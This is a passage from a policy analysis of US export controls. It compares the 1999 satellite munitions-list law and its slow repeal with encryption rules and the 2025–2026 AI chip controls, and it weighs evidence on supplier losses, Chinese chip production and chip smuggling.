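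Adrian concluded that governments cannot assign encryption by nationality, because internet traffic constantly crosses borders. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its users in June 2026. Hosted models give a company more control than encryption software did, because users have to log in and the company can change the rules for all of them in a day. Published weights are more like the export keys, since old copies can stay in use for just as long.

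## Satellites, Congress and the cost of fixing a classification in law

The Clinton administration could relax the encryption controls by rewriting its own regulations, but it could not do the same for commercial satellites, because Congress put them on the munitions list by law in 1998. They stayed there for about 15 years, even after the Defense Department had come to favor removing many of them. By December 2026, Congress was close to writing controls on AI chips into law as well.

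### How satellites changed lists

A commercial communications satellite carries telephone calls, television and data, but the rocket that launches it has much in common with a long-range missile. The State Department traditionally controlled satellite exports under its rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Presidents moved commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's less restrictive dual-use list in two steps, in 1992 and 1996.

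US companies launched some of their satellites on Chinese rockets, and in February 1996 one of these, a Long March 3B, crashed with the American-built Intelsat 708 on board. Engineers from Loral and Hughes, two US satellite makers, reviewed China's analysis of the failure and pointed to two other possible causes. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), the Defense Department concluded that the engineers had very likely led China to the real cause, and that the companies had broken export law by helping without a license. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of possible missile technology transfers, lists settlements of $20 million by Loral in 2002 and $32 million by Hughes and Boeing in early 2003.

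A House committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, investigated the scandal. Lawmakers knew of it when they passed the law returning satellites to the munitions list, but they did not yet have the committee's findings. The committee approved its classified report later, on December 30, 1998, and the public version appeared only the following May. The Air Force study nonetheless presents the satellites' return to the list as a result of the Cox report.

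They put it in the annual defense authorization act. The satellite provisions appear in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999, Sections 1511-1522*:

- Section 1513 moved all satellites and related items on the Commerce list to the munitions list on March 15, 1999.
- Section 1516 defined related items to include satellite fuel, ground equipment, test equipment and replacement parts.
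- Section 1514 required Defense Department officials to monitor every aspect of a foreign launch, at the exporter's expense. If the launch failed, US companies needed a State Department license to help investigate.

Section 1514 exempted launches in NATO countries and other major allies, or by their nationals. Section 1513 had no such exception, so a company selling a television satellite to a French operator came under the rules for weapons. The law firm Milbank notes in *ITAR Reform* that the law effectively took away the President's authority to decide which list satellites belonged on. Satellites became the only dual-use items that a statute required the government to treat as weapons.

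### What the companies reported

In October 2006 the National Security Space Office, a US government body, started a study of the industry's health. BIS sent a mandatory survey to 274 companies and business units in February 2007, and 202 of them answered: 40 prime contractors, 82 subcontractors and 80 suppliers of simpler parts and materials. The researchers compared the answers with launch records and market data. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that:

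- The US share of commercial communications satellite manufacturing had fallen by 20 percent since 1999. For satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which circle the Earth once a day, it had fallen by 10 percent.
- Companies said ITAR had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006.
- Complying with export controls cost the industry an average of $49 million a year, and the cost rose by 37 percent over the period.

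The companies' foreign sales in those four years were about $13.6 billion, and the lost sales would have raised them by about 17 percent. But the loss was only 1.4 percent of their total sales, which were about $173 billion and mostly to American customers. The industry's annual sales grew by 44 percent between 2003 and 2006, and most companies were at low financial risk.

The State Department refused fewer than 1 percent of license applications in this period. Companies blamed most of their lost sales on slow processing. An agreement to give a foreign customer technical help took more than three months on average to approve. A low refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a control does little harm.

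These figures are open to doubt because companies that wanted looser rules estimated their own losses, and a company often cannot tell whether it lost an order because of licensing, price or quality. Making the survey mandatory reduced the risk that only aggrieved companies would answer, but companies could still be tempted to blame the government.

The Washington research institute CSIS published a second study in February 2008. Tom Young, a former Lockheed Martin executive, William Ballhaus of the Aerospace Corporation and Pierre Chao of CSIS chaired its working group, according to beSpacific's *Briefing of the Working Group*. The group concluded that the controls had weakened the industry, especially smaller suppliers, because they relied on exports to help pay for research. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AIA backs study that claims export controls have hurt the satellite business*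 says the group's evidence was a survey of more than 200 US companies. That sounds like the BIS survey from the year before, so the two studies may not be independent.

The Air Force study partly supports the finding about suppliers, because it found that compliance was a much heavier burden for them. But it also found that research spending had grown by about 8 percent a year since 2003, mostly among subcontractors and smaller suppliers. They may have been spending more to keep up with foreign competitors, but they could evidently still do research.

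### Other reasons for the decline

Demand for satellites fell after the telecommunications boom of the 1990s. Worldwide revenue from building them dropped from $12.4 billion in 1998 to $7.8 billion in 2005, then recovered to $12 billion in 2006. The slump probably hit American satellites harder than others, which would have reduced the American share of the market. In the late 1990s American companies had launched large fleets of low-orbit satellites for the telephone networks Iridium and Globalstar, and both operators later went bankrupt.

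Once those fleets were complete, the US share of all communications satellites was likely to fall whatever the export rules were. The US share of geosynchronous satellites, which excludes the fleets, fell only half as much and is the better measure of the law's possible effect.

European competition is harder to separate from the effect of the law. Companies ranked foreign governments' preference for domestic suppliers as the second biggest barrier to sales abroad, after US export controls. Europe had its own reasons to want a satellite industry. But some American companies claimed that the European Space Agency had told European manufacturers to find suppliers outside the United States, and the agency paid for the development of competing products. If they were right, the law helped create some of the competition.

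Foreign manufacturers also advertised products as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained no controlled American parts and needed no US license. In July 2007 a Chinese rocket launched Chinasat 6B, a communications satellite that the European company Thales Alenia Space had built without such parts. China could buy a modern Western satellite and launch it on its own rocket, an arrangement American manufacturers could not offer. This one sale shows that a foreign supplier could get around the law, though not how much business the United States lost.

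The dates also make the comparison less reliable. The Air Force study used 1994 to 1998 as its period before the change, but the State Department still controlled communications satellites in the first two of those years, according to the same study. American companies probably lost some sales because of the law, especially through delays, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the slump and foreign competition.

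### Why repeal took almost 14 years

Attempts to change the law began soon after it took effect, but bills in 2000, 2001 and 2004 all failed. The first would have returned communications satellites to Commerce, and the second would have done the same while letting the State and Defense departments review every application. The third was narrower and would have let companies send marketing information to NATO allies, Australia, Japan and New Zealand without a license.

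The executive branch could adjust procedures but not the classification. President Clinton approved 17 measures in 2000, some of them to speed up licensing, and the State Department later hired more licensing officers and began to accept electronic applications. Even so, GAO concluded in 2005 that the arms export system "has not undergone fundamental changes".

In an April 2012 report to Congress, the Defense Department proposed letting the administration move communications and remote-sensing satellites to the Commerce list, Breaking Defense reported. A coalition of aerospace companies, unions and policy experts had been pressing for reform for years. Section 1261 of a defense act that President Obama signed on January 2, 2013, repealed the 1999 requirement, according to the Office of Space Commerce. The State and Commerce departments proposed new rules that May and adopted them in 2014.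 The 2013 act still banned exporting the newly released satellites to China or launching them there.

Concern about Chinese missiles was a constant cause and can explain why Congress kept that ban. It explains less well why the law treated a sale to a NATO ally like a sale of weapons for almost 14 years. A defender could answer that an ally might pass the technology on, and that Congress had several chances to change the law and did not take them.

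The law's long survival doesn't fit Pierson's theory well, because its costs gradually built a coalition against it instead of reinforcing it. The law could last without any self-reinforcing process because changing it required the House, the Senate and normally the President to agree at the same time.

If the House, the Senate and the President each favored repeal in half of all two-year Congresses, independently of one another, all three would agree in one Congress out of eight, and repeal would take 16 years on average. A President who could act alone, with the same chance of favoring the change, would take four years on average. Because politicians influence one another, the true difference is probably smaller.

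The history of satellite controls supports the same conclusion. Presidents changed the satellites' classification twice between 1992 and 1996, but then no President could change it until 2013. Comparing the same product before and after the law avoids many of the problems of comparing different technologies, but the scandal might have made any President slower to relax the controls even without the law.

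### How long other reversals took

The next table compares the satellite law with four other controls.

| Control | Legal form | Start | Reversal | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites on the munitions list | Statute | March 1999 | Repealed January 2013, new rules in 2014 | Almost 14 years to repeal, about 15 to new rules |
| Encryption on the Commerce list | Regulation | December 1996 | Most limits dropped January 2000 | About 3 years |
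| AI Diffusion Rule | Regulation | January 2025 | Enforcement abandoned May 2025, partly rescinded November 2026 | 4 months, or 22 to partial rescission |
| Nvidia's H20 | Letter | April 2025 | First licenses by August 2025 | About 4 months |
| Anthropic's models | Letter | June 12, 2026 | Lifted June 30, 2026 | 18 days |

The letters took the least time to reverse and the statute took the most, as one would expect if legal form mattered. But the five reversals are not equivalent, since Nvidia still needed a license for the H20 after August 2025 and encryption is still a controlled category. The encryption figure also depends on the starting date, because the State Department had restricted encryption for decades before 1996.

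Part of the difference in duration could come from the concern behind each control rather than its legal form. Congress is more likely to pass a statute when many members expect a danger to last, while an agency may send a letter because it wants a quick and possibly temporary measure. The table also leaves out controls that nobody has reversed, such as the classification that followed the August 2022 letter to Nvidia, which was still in force four years later. Other letters may have lasted just as long without becoming public.

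### Who wants to keep or change the AI controls

Support for tighter chip controls is strongest in Congress. Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, who lead their parties on the Senate Banking Committee, want to restrict sales to China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in November 2026 that there was "a developing consensus" for this, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The Megaspeed scandal had just made it politically harder to oppose new controls, but lawmakers had already been working on the bills for months.

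Several advocacy groups support them too. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* names FDD Action, American Compass and Americans for Responsible Innovation as supporters of that bill. They mainly argue that American chips should not help the Chinese military, and that the executive branch has been too willing to trade security for sales.

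The White House has sometimes taken the other side. Lawfare reports that the White House AI adviser criticized the AI OVERWATCH Act and that conservative influencers attacked it, while national security experts praised it. The dispute is partly about whether Congress or the President should control export policy. A President who wants to use chip licenses in trade talks has a reason to oppose such a law even if he shares its aims.

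BIS asked Congress for $301 million to enforce its existing rules, up from $122 million, S&P Global reported in July 2026. Members of both parties questioned the agency's priorities at a budget hearing. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine its policies before paying for more enforcement. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, asked why BIS had not acted on an October 2025 letter in which four committee chairmen had identified high-risk sectors.

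BIS had also added no one to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008 according to CSIS. A staff shortage could slow listings, but it does not easily explain a complete stop. Reuters reported the administration's "refusal" to add dozens of Chinese companies, which suggests a deliberate policy. More enforcement money would help BIS find smuggled chips, but would not by itself lead the administration to list more buyers.

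The bureau's capacity may matter more for path dependence because an agency with few people to write rules has a reason to reuse its existing definitions. Satellite companies saw this risk in 2007, when almost 60 percent of the remedies they suggested were for more frequent updates to the control lists. However, nobody has shown that a lack of staff kept 3A090 in use, and officials have revised it several times.

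Nvidia and AMD are the main opponents of the bills. Mills (2026) reported in September, in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, that both were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defense bill. Both have a direct financial interest in sales to China, in addition to Jensen Huang's argument about American influence. They could also cite the satellite industry's experience as a warning about foreign substitutes.

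Cloud companies want to put chips in foreign data centers, but restrictions on sales to China can leave more chips for them. Amazon and Microsoft reportedly supported the GAIN AI Act in 2025 for this reason. Satellite manufacturers had few American competitors who gained from the 1999 law, so industry and labor could unite against it. A coalition to repeal a chip law would probably find it harder to win over the whole technology industry.

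### The GAIN AI Act and the Chip Security Act

The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other arms-embargoed countries. Senators included it in their 2025 defense bill, but Congress dropped it from the final version after Nvidia led a lobbying campaign with White House support, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). BIS's January 2026 rule on the H200 soon adopted a similar idea, requiring exporters to show that Chinese orders will not delay American ones. BIS can remove this requirement whenever it wants, which it could not have done if Congress had written the priority for American buyers into law.

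The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. A version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. This could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure that helps reveal whether someone has diverted a chip to a forbidden country. The March text would let the department accept periodic inspections instead of location tracking, although Reuters describes the bill as requiring companies to track their chips.

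Laiba Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal background, criticizes that option in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. She argues that inspections should be random, because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move its chips first. She also argues that a one-year deadline is too long for such a fast-moving technology. Her first objection is sound if Commerce schedules inspections predictably, though the March text does not require it to. The one-year deadline is a maximum, so officials could act earlier.

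This act would create a new duty rather than write the present classification into law. The Commerce Department would choose the tracking mechanism and could replace one that failed. But if chipmakers built tracking into their hardware, the tracking could outlast the law, as export-grade encryption outlasted the rules that led to it.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Of the three bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act would do most to turn a rule that officials can revise into a statute. Representative Brian Mast introduced it in the House as H.R. 6875, and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the effort in the Senate. It would apply a procedure used for arms sales since 1976 to licenses for advanced AI chips (FDD Action, 2026). The chips would stay on the Commerce list, but Congress would treat their export somewhat like weapons exports.

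As introduced in the House, the bill would work as follows, according to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*:

1. Old licenses for covered chips going to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro would end as soon as the bill became law.
2. Officials would deny all new ones until 14 days after the government had sent Congress a national security strategy.
3. After that, they would send Congress the file on each proposed license at least 30 days before approving it, including the chips' specifications and the names of the users.
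4. Congress could block the license during that time by passing a joint resolution.

The first step would have canceled any unused approvals among the 879,868 chips in the House records. The third could add 30 days to a licensing process that should now take at most 90 days. The fourth has limited force because the President can veto a joint resolution. In 2019, Congress passed three against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed them all and Congress did not override him. The review would mainly give Congress information and time to object.

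The bill's definitions come largely from the existing controls. According to the text published by the U.S. Congress, S. 4456, which appears to be the Senate counterpart, covers chips classified under 3A090 or related entries, as well as any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. If BIS later removed the H200 from 3A090, the chip would still need congressional review because its TPP is 15,832. BIS could bring more chips under the law by adding them to 3A090, but it could not exempt chips that meet the TPP threshold by removing them.

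The House version would also cover any chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more. Nvidia's H20 far exceeds that, so the bill would write into law a control that BIS has so far imposed on the chip only by letter. The House text would exempt chips not designed or marketed for data centers.

The bill would lock in the review requirement and the list of countries, which only Congress could change. The technical limits would be easier to update. PolicySoup's *H.R. 6875 (119th) Bill Overview* notes that the Operating Committee for Export Policy, an interagency body, could revise them, a power Congress gave nobody over satellites in 1998. Officials could then raise the limits as chips improve, without the six-month delays that slowed changes to the 1998 notice requirement for computers.

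The chip bill would also damage trade with allies less than the satellite law did, because it covers only six countries. A French company could buy American chips without waiting for Congress, so it would have less reason to look for substitutes than French satellite buyers did.

WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that the bill entered the Senate's version of the annual defense bill in July 2026. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval in early December removed the last obstacle to adding the chip measures.

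On December 9 the House's final version of the package included the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, along with the MATCH Act, which would press allies to limit sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass them within days. It did not name the Remote Access Security Act among the bills.

The December version of AI OVERWATCH aims to ban sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Until the ban expired, BIS could not relax its policy on those chips as it did for the H200 in January 2026. If the ban ends automatically after 18 months, Congress would have to act to keep it, whereas it had to act to end the satellite law. A temporary ban could still become permanent in practice if lawmakers renewed it every year in the defense bill, which Congress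 has passed annually for more than half a century.

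## What the controls have done to the chip industry

In 2026 supporters of the chip bills in Congress argued that keeping American chips out of China would slow its AI industry. Opponents answered that it would mainly help Chinese chipmakers. The two sides may be describing parts of the same feedback:

1. A US control makes American chips scarce or unreliable in China, so Chinese companies buy more from Chinese suppliers.
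2. Those suppliers use the extra money and experience to improve their chips, which makes later US controls less effective.
3. US officials respond by tightening the controls, or by relaxing them to win customers back.

After China banned American AI chips in 2025, President Trump softened the US restrictions, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*. A year later, officials tightened them with the remote access rule, which *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) described as closing a loophole.

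If the feedback is strong, the controls could create path dependence in the chip industry even where BIS can easily repeal them. For example, a Chinese company that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips might not return to Nvidia when the rules allow it.

### American suppliers and their Chinese customers

The most careful study of the first step is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It covers lists of restricted buyers, such as the Entity List, and not ECCN 3A090. Crosignani, Han and colleagues found 732 Chinese organizations that BIS had put on three such lists, 497 of them companies. They then searched for the organizations' suppliers in FactSet Revere, a commercial database of links between firms. Ninety-two of the organizations had American suppliers in the database, and 176 suppliers had a link that overlapped with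 the listing.

The economists compared these suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer, or none yet. They followed both groups from three years before a listing to three years after it. In simplified form, their equation for a company's revenue or any other outcome is:

**Outcome = βⱼ + company effect + industry, size and year effect + error**

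The company effect removes lasting differences between companies. The next term removes changes shared that year by all companies of the same size and industry, such as a slump in electronics. βⱼ is the extra change in affected companies from the year before the listing to j years after it, and it is zero for the comparison group.

The economists used a different method for share prices. A share's abnormal return is its actual return minus the return that a standard model predicts from movements in the wider market. They added up the abnormal returns around each of 250 listings, which affected 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022.

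| Outcome for affected US suppliers | Change after a customer's listing |
|---|---|
| Share price, over 20 days | −2.5% |
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Number of employees | −6.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by 25% of its average |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers | +50% to +75% |
| New relationships with Chinese customers | −60% to −68% |

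The fall in share prices cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, and all 156 together about $130 billion. Banks also lent less to affected companies and charged them more. Within three years, the suppliers had not found enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to replace the Chinese ones they lost.

They also pulled back from Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. The economists suggest that companies feared further listings or that an unlisted customer would pass their products on to a listed one. A control on one buyer therefore reduced sales to others, which gave more Chinese companies a reason to look for new suppliers.

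Chinese companies on the US export control list found other suppliers. They ended more relationships with American suppliers than comparable Chinese companies did, but they also formed more new ones with Chinese suppliers, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. In a sample of 6,372 non-US companies that sold to China, revenue rose at those with listed customers, especially if they came from countries allied with the United States. The Dutch company ASML, for example, sold chipmaking machines to listed Chinese companies for years before its own government restricted the trade.

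These results support the first step of the feedback, with some reservations. The database counts supplier relationships but doesn't measure quality, and a new supplier may sell a worse product than the old one. It also relies on public information such as company filings and press releases, and listed Chinese companies have good reason to stop mentioning American suppliers and to advertise Chinese ones.

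The losses may also be somewhat overstated because of how the economists chose cases for their main analysis of company accounts. They excluded 17 of 156 cases, in which BIS had listed a customer several times and the first listing had not caused the supplier's worst share-price reaction. They report similar but less precise results with all cases included.

The study also provides little evidence about 3A090 itself, because BIS created it in October 2022, shortly before the data on share prices and company accounts end.

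*Back & Forth 5*, from the research institute CSIS, replies to Marco Macchiavelli, one of the economists. It accepts that controls reduce American companies' sales, but argues that their position relative to foreign competitors matters more, and that the real danger comes from competitors who sell what Americans may not. This is a fair objection to judging the controls by lost revenue alone. But the study found that foreign suppliers were making the sales that American companies could not, so the objection supports controls only if allies join them.

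### What is known about Chinese firms

There is little research on how the controls have affected China's chip industry. Export controls usually cover a few specialized products, so it is hard to find comparable companies that the controls did not affect. Progress in sensitive technologies is also hard to measure because the companies and governments involved often keep it secret.

*Mapping US-China technology decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) is the main study of Chinese innovation that Crosignani and colleagues cite. It measures how much each country's technology depends on the other's, and examines how US export controls and Chinese industrial policy affected Chinese companies' productivity and the quality of their innovation. In Crosignani and colleagues' summary, the controls unintentionally encouraged Chinese innovation that relied less on American technology.

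That only partly supports the second step of the feedback, because a company can develop many ideas for replacing an American component and still be unable to mass-produce a replacement.

Other accounts describe what the Chinese government did. *Innovation under Pressure* reports that chip companies worked with ministries in Beijing and with local governments, including those of Shenzhen and Shanghai, to advance the whole industry faster than planned. It calls replacing foreign chipmaking equipment Beijing's top industrial policy priority. In ITIF's *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026), Daniel Castro similarly concludes that the restrictions created friction for China but sped up its drive for self-sufficiency. Both readings of Chinese policy are plausible, but neither account shows how much more the industry produced as a result.

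### Nvidia without China

Nvidia's recent results differ sharply from those of the suppliers in the New York Fed study. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ended October 25, 2026, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China that quarter, equal to 2.2 percent of its data center revenue.

Nvidia expected revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no sales of data center processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). So Nvidia found other customers, which most affected suppliers did not. The worldwide AI boom helped, because other buyers could take the chips that China did not get.

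The Chinese market still matters to Nvidia. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, expects Huawei, Cambricon and others to benefit from Nvidia's absence. The $70 billion is an investment analyst's estimate of what they could gain, not of their current sales.

Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 percent to zero. In *Nvidia*, a blog post very critical of the company, Dubitsky (2026) calls this a lie because Chinese companies kept getting its chips in other ways. The disagreement is partly about what to count. Nvidia's lawful sales inside China fell close to zero for a time, though they recovered briefly. Its share of the chips that Chinese companies use is much higher, because many companies rent Nvidia chips abroad or buy smuggled ones.

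### How many chips can China make?

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chip manufacturer, makes processors for Huawei. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, and projected 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts individual dies, and "advanced" here means the 7-nanometer generation of manufacturing or better. SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry, called these estimates conservative. Huawei was also building its own factories.

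A 300-millimeter wafer has room for about 80 dies of 650 square millimeters, a typical size for a large AI processor. The number of working dies per year is therefore:

**Wafers per month × 12 × 80 × share of dies that work**

At 60,000 wafers a month and a 40 percent success rate, SMIC could make about 23 million dies a year for Huawei's Ascend AI chips if it made nothing else. This agrees with SemiAnalysis' statement that SMIC could make tens of millions a year under the same condition. But SMIC also needs that capacity for phone processors and other products.

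Actual output has been far smaller. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and private estimates were higher. But even several times that number would have used only a small part of SMIC's capacity. Some of Huawei's earlier chips were also not fully Chinese, because they used dies from TSMC, millions of which Huawei had obtained through Sophgo.

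High-bandwidth memory probably limits output more than wafers do. Huawei relied on a stock it had bought from Samsung, and in December 2024 BIS added the memory to 3A090. Once the stock ran out, Huawei would have to use Chinese memory, smuggle in foreign memory or make fewer chips. Chinese companies were developing their own, but there is no reliable public figure for how much they produced in 2026.

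The shortage affects training less than inference because training depends less on fast memory. Huawei might still be able to build useful training systems from chips with slower memory, at a higher cost.

The controls on memory and chipmaking equipment therefore seem to have hurt Chinese production most. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* similarly found that the United States had some success in keeping the newest equipment out of China, but that its barriers against finished chips were porous.

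### Restricted chips that reached China anyway

*No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article from December 4 (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. The figure excludes chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, according to *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026).

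In public trade statistics, China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. Some difference is normal, because Taiwan records where it ships a product while China records where the product was made. A server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between the two only in the Chinese figures.

These statistics also include ordinary servers, which companies may export freely. To distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones, Nanos and colleagues divided the value of shipments through Indonesia and Malaysia by the number of units. The average was $350,000 to $450,000, roughly the price of a server full of advanced AI chips, and it rose sharply in 2026. They estimated that the trade was worth at least $11 billion that year.

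The method is reasonable but indirect. A high average price suggests that many of the servers contained AI chips, but it cannot show which chips they were or whether a sale broke the law. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest flow went through the United States, but for that flow they rely on private data that outsiders cannot check.

Individual cases give a second way to judge the total. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, collects several:

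- **Megaspeed** imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's audit at first failed to find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.
- **Alice Huang**, its former head, allegedly helped move about 240,000 banned chips worth at least $7.5 billion into China. Some of these may be the same chips that Megaspeed bought.
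- **OBON**, a Bangkok company, reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers in a case that led to charges against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of power, a large part of all the data center capacity in Thailand.

The OBON figures imply about 40 megawatts for every billion dollars of servers. At that rate, the allegations about Alice Huang and OBON together amount to about 400 megawatts, and the $11 billion in the trade statistics to about 440. Public evidence could account for 30 to 55 percent of SemiAnalysis' estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, depending on how much the allegations and the trade statistics overlap. The full estimate is plausible, but much of it depends on data that SemiAnalysis sells to its subscribers.

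Licensed sales were much smaller. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since December 2025. That may be too low, because he wrote a few days before Nvidia reported its $2.4 billion in sales. Those sales would average $60,000 per chip for 40,000 chips, well above the roughly $34,000 implied by Megaspeed's purchases. But Nvidia's sales may include chips sent to Hong Kong, where many were waiting for Chinese approval.

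### China's share of computing power

Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad provide almost half of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Chinese chips and lawfully imported American ones provide the rest. If the estimate is right, Chinese manufacturers had not come close to replacing Nvidia by late 2026, four years after the first chip controls.

No equally direct estimate compares this total with American computing power, but Nvidia's sales indicate the scale. Huang has put Nvidia's share of a one-gigawatt data center at about $35 billion. At that price, the company's data center revenue in a single quarter corresponds to about three gigawatts, nearly all of it outside China. The restricted chips that SemiAnalysis traced to China would then equal about six weeks of Nvidia's current sales. Most of those chips were probably older and less efficient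 models, so the gap in computing power is likely wider than the gap in electricity. Nvidia's sales also leave out the chips that American companies use from AMD, Google and others.

Black-market prices also suggest scarcity. After a steep rise, a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the Chinese black market in November 2026, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Buyers probably wouldn't pay that much and take the legal risk if a Chinese supplier offered similar performance.

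### What the November rule changed

The remote access rule quickly affected business. Nanos and colleagues, citing the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz, write that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data center operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips, and banks suspended loans for related projects.

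SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled in the about two weeks since November 19, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. This figure does not measure permanent losses, because some of the delayed business may resume once operators get licenses or find other tenants. An American cloud company could also take over a contract that a foreign competitor has lost.

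Some of the $12.58 billion might have disappeared even without the new rule. Downing had reported ten days earlier that Nvidia was requiring its overseas cloud partners to keep at least 51 percent of their business non-Chinese. The Megaspeed scandal had also made lenders and suppliers more cautious.

A week before the rule, Patel and colleagues warned that such a policy could help Chinese chipmakers. They argued that as long as Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips abroad, the profits go to American firms, the US government can cut off access, and China is at least slightly less motivated to use its own chips. They preferred restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Their argument fits the feedback well, since a company that can no longer rent has one more reason to buy from Huawei. But Huawei can meet the extra demand only if it gets enough memory, so many customers may have less computing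 power in the short run.

SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese AI companies to move more of their training to China and run finished models abroad. The rule's limit for each data center favors this split. If companies do this, demand for Chinese chips should grow first in training, where a shortage of fast memory does the least harm.

### Would China have done this anyway?

China was subsidizing its chip industry long before 3A090 took effect in 2022. It set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. A second fund followed in 2019 with about 204 billion, 47 percent more than the first, and a third in 2024 with 344 billion, 69 percent more than the second. The government was therefore already increasing its support before the controls, and did so somewhat faster afterwards.

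Even this small acceleration is hard to attribute to the 2022 rules. The United States had put the memory maker Jinhua on the Entity List in 2018, Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, so the 2019 fund may have been partly a response to controls. Starting the comparison in 2014 avoids that problem but includes a decade of other changes in China's economy and politics.

People who think the controls made little difference can point out that China built leading industries in solar panels and electric cars without them. The best reply is that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers, which subsidies for factories had not done. Before the controls, a Chinese internet company had little reason to try a Huawei chip when it could buy a better one from Nvidia, whose software its engineers already knew.

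The Chinese government has since created some of the demand for Chinese chips by discouraging purchases of the H20 and H200 and withholding approval for large imports. Chinese chipmakers would therefore have gained business in 2026 even if the United States had lifted every restriction. Beijing might never have taken this step without the earlier American controls, which showed that Washington could cut off supplies at any time. But it also wanted independence from foreign technology for its own sake.

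### A test with rare earths

China's own export controls test the same mechanism in the other direction. After a territorial dispute with Japan in 2010, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and many other products. At the time it was nearly the only seller of most of them. Prices abroad rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level and stayed high for about five years, until China relaxed the restrictions after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

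Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) studied what happened to industries that used rare earths in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*. They calculated how much of each element an industry needed and how easily it could use something else, then compared industries that depended heavily on rare earths with the rest. They used a language model to pick out patents that improved the use of rare earths. The research drew on nearly 30,000 patents, according to NDTV's *Harvard Study Says China's Rare Earth Restrictions Drive Innovation Abroad*.

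Companies outside China began to patent many more ways of using rare earths efficiently or replacing them. Exports from industries that depend on rare earths also grew faster. An industry one standard deviation more sensitive to rare earths than average gained an extra 0.35 percentage points of export growth a year between 2010 and 2018, compared with 2002 to 2009, or almost 3 percent over eight years. Dependent industries in China, which still had plenty of the metals, saw no similar growth.

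The explanation depends on how hard an input is to replace. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is low if a company cannot easily use something else. If rare earths become p times as expensive compared with labor, a company's spending on them compared with labor changes by a factor of:

**p^(1 − σ)**

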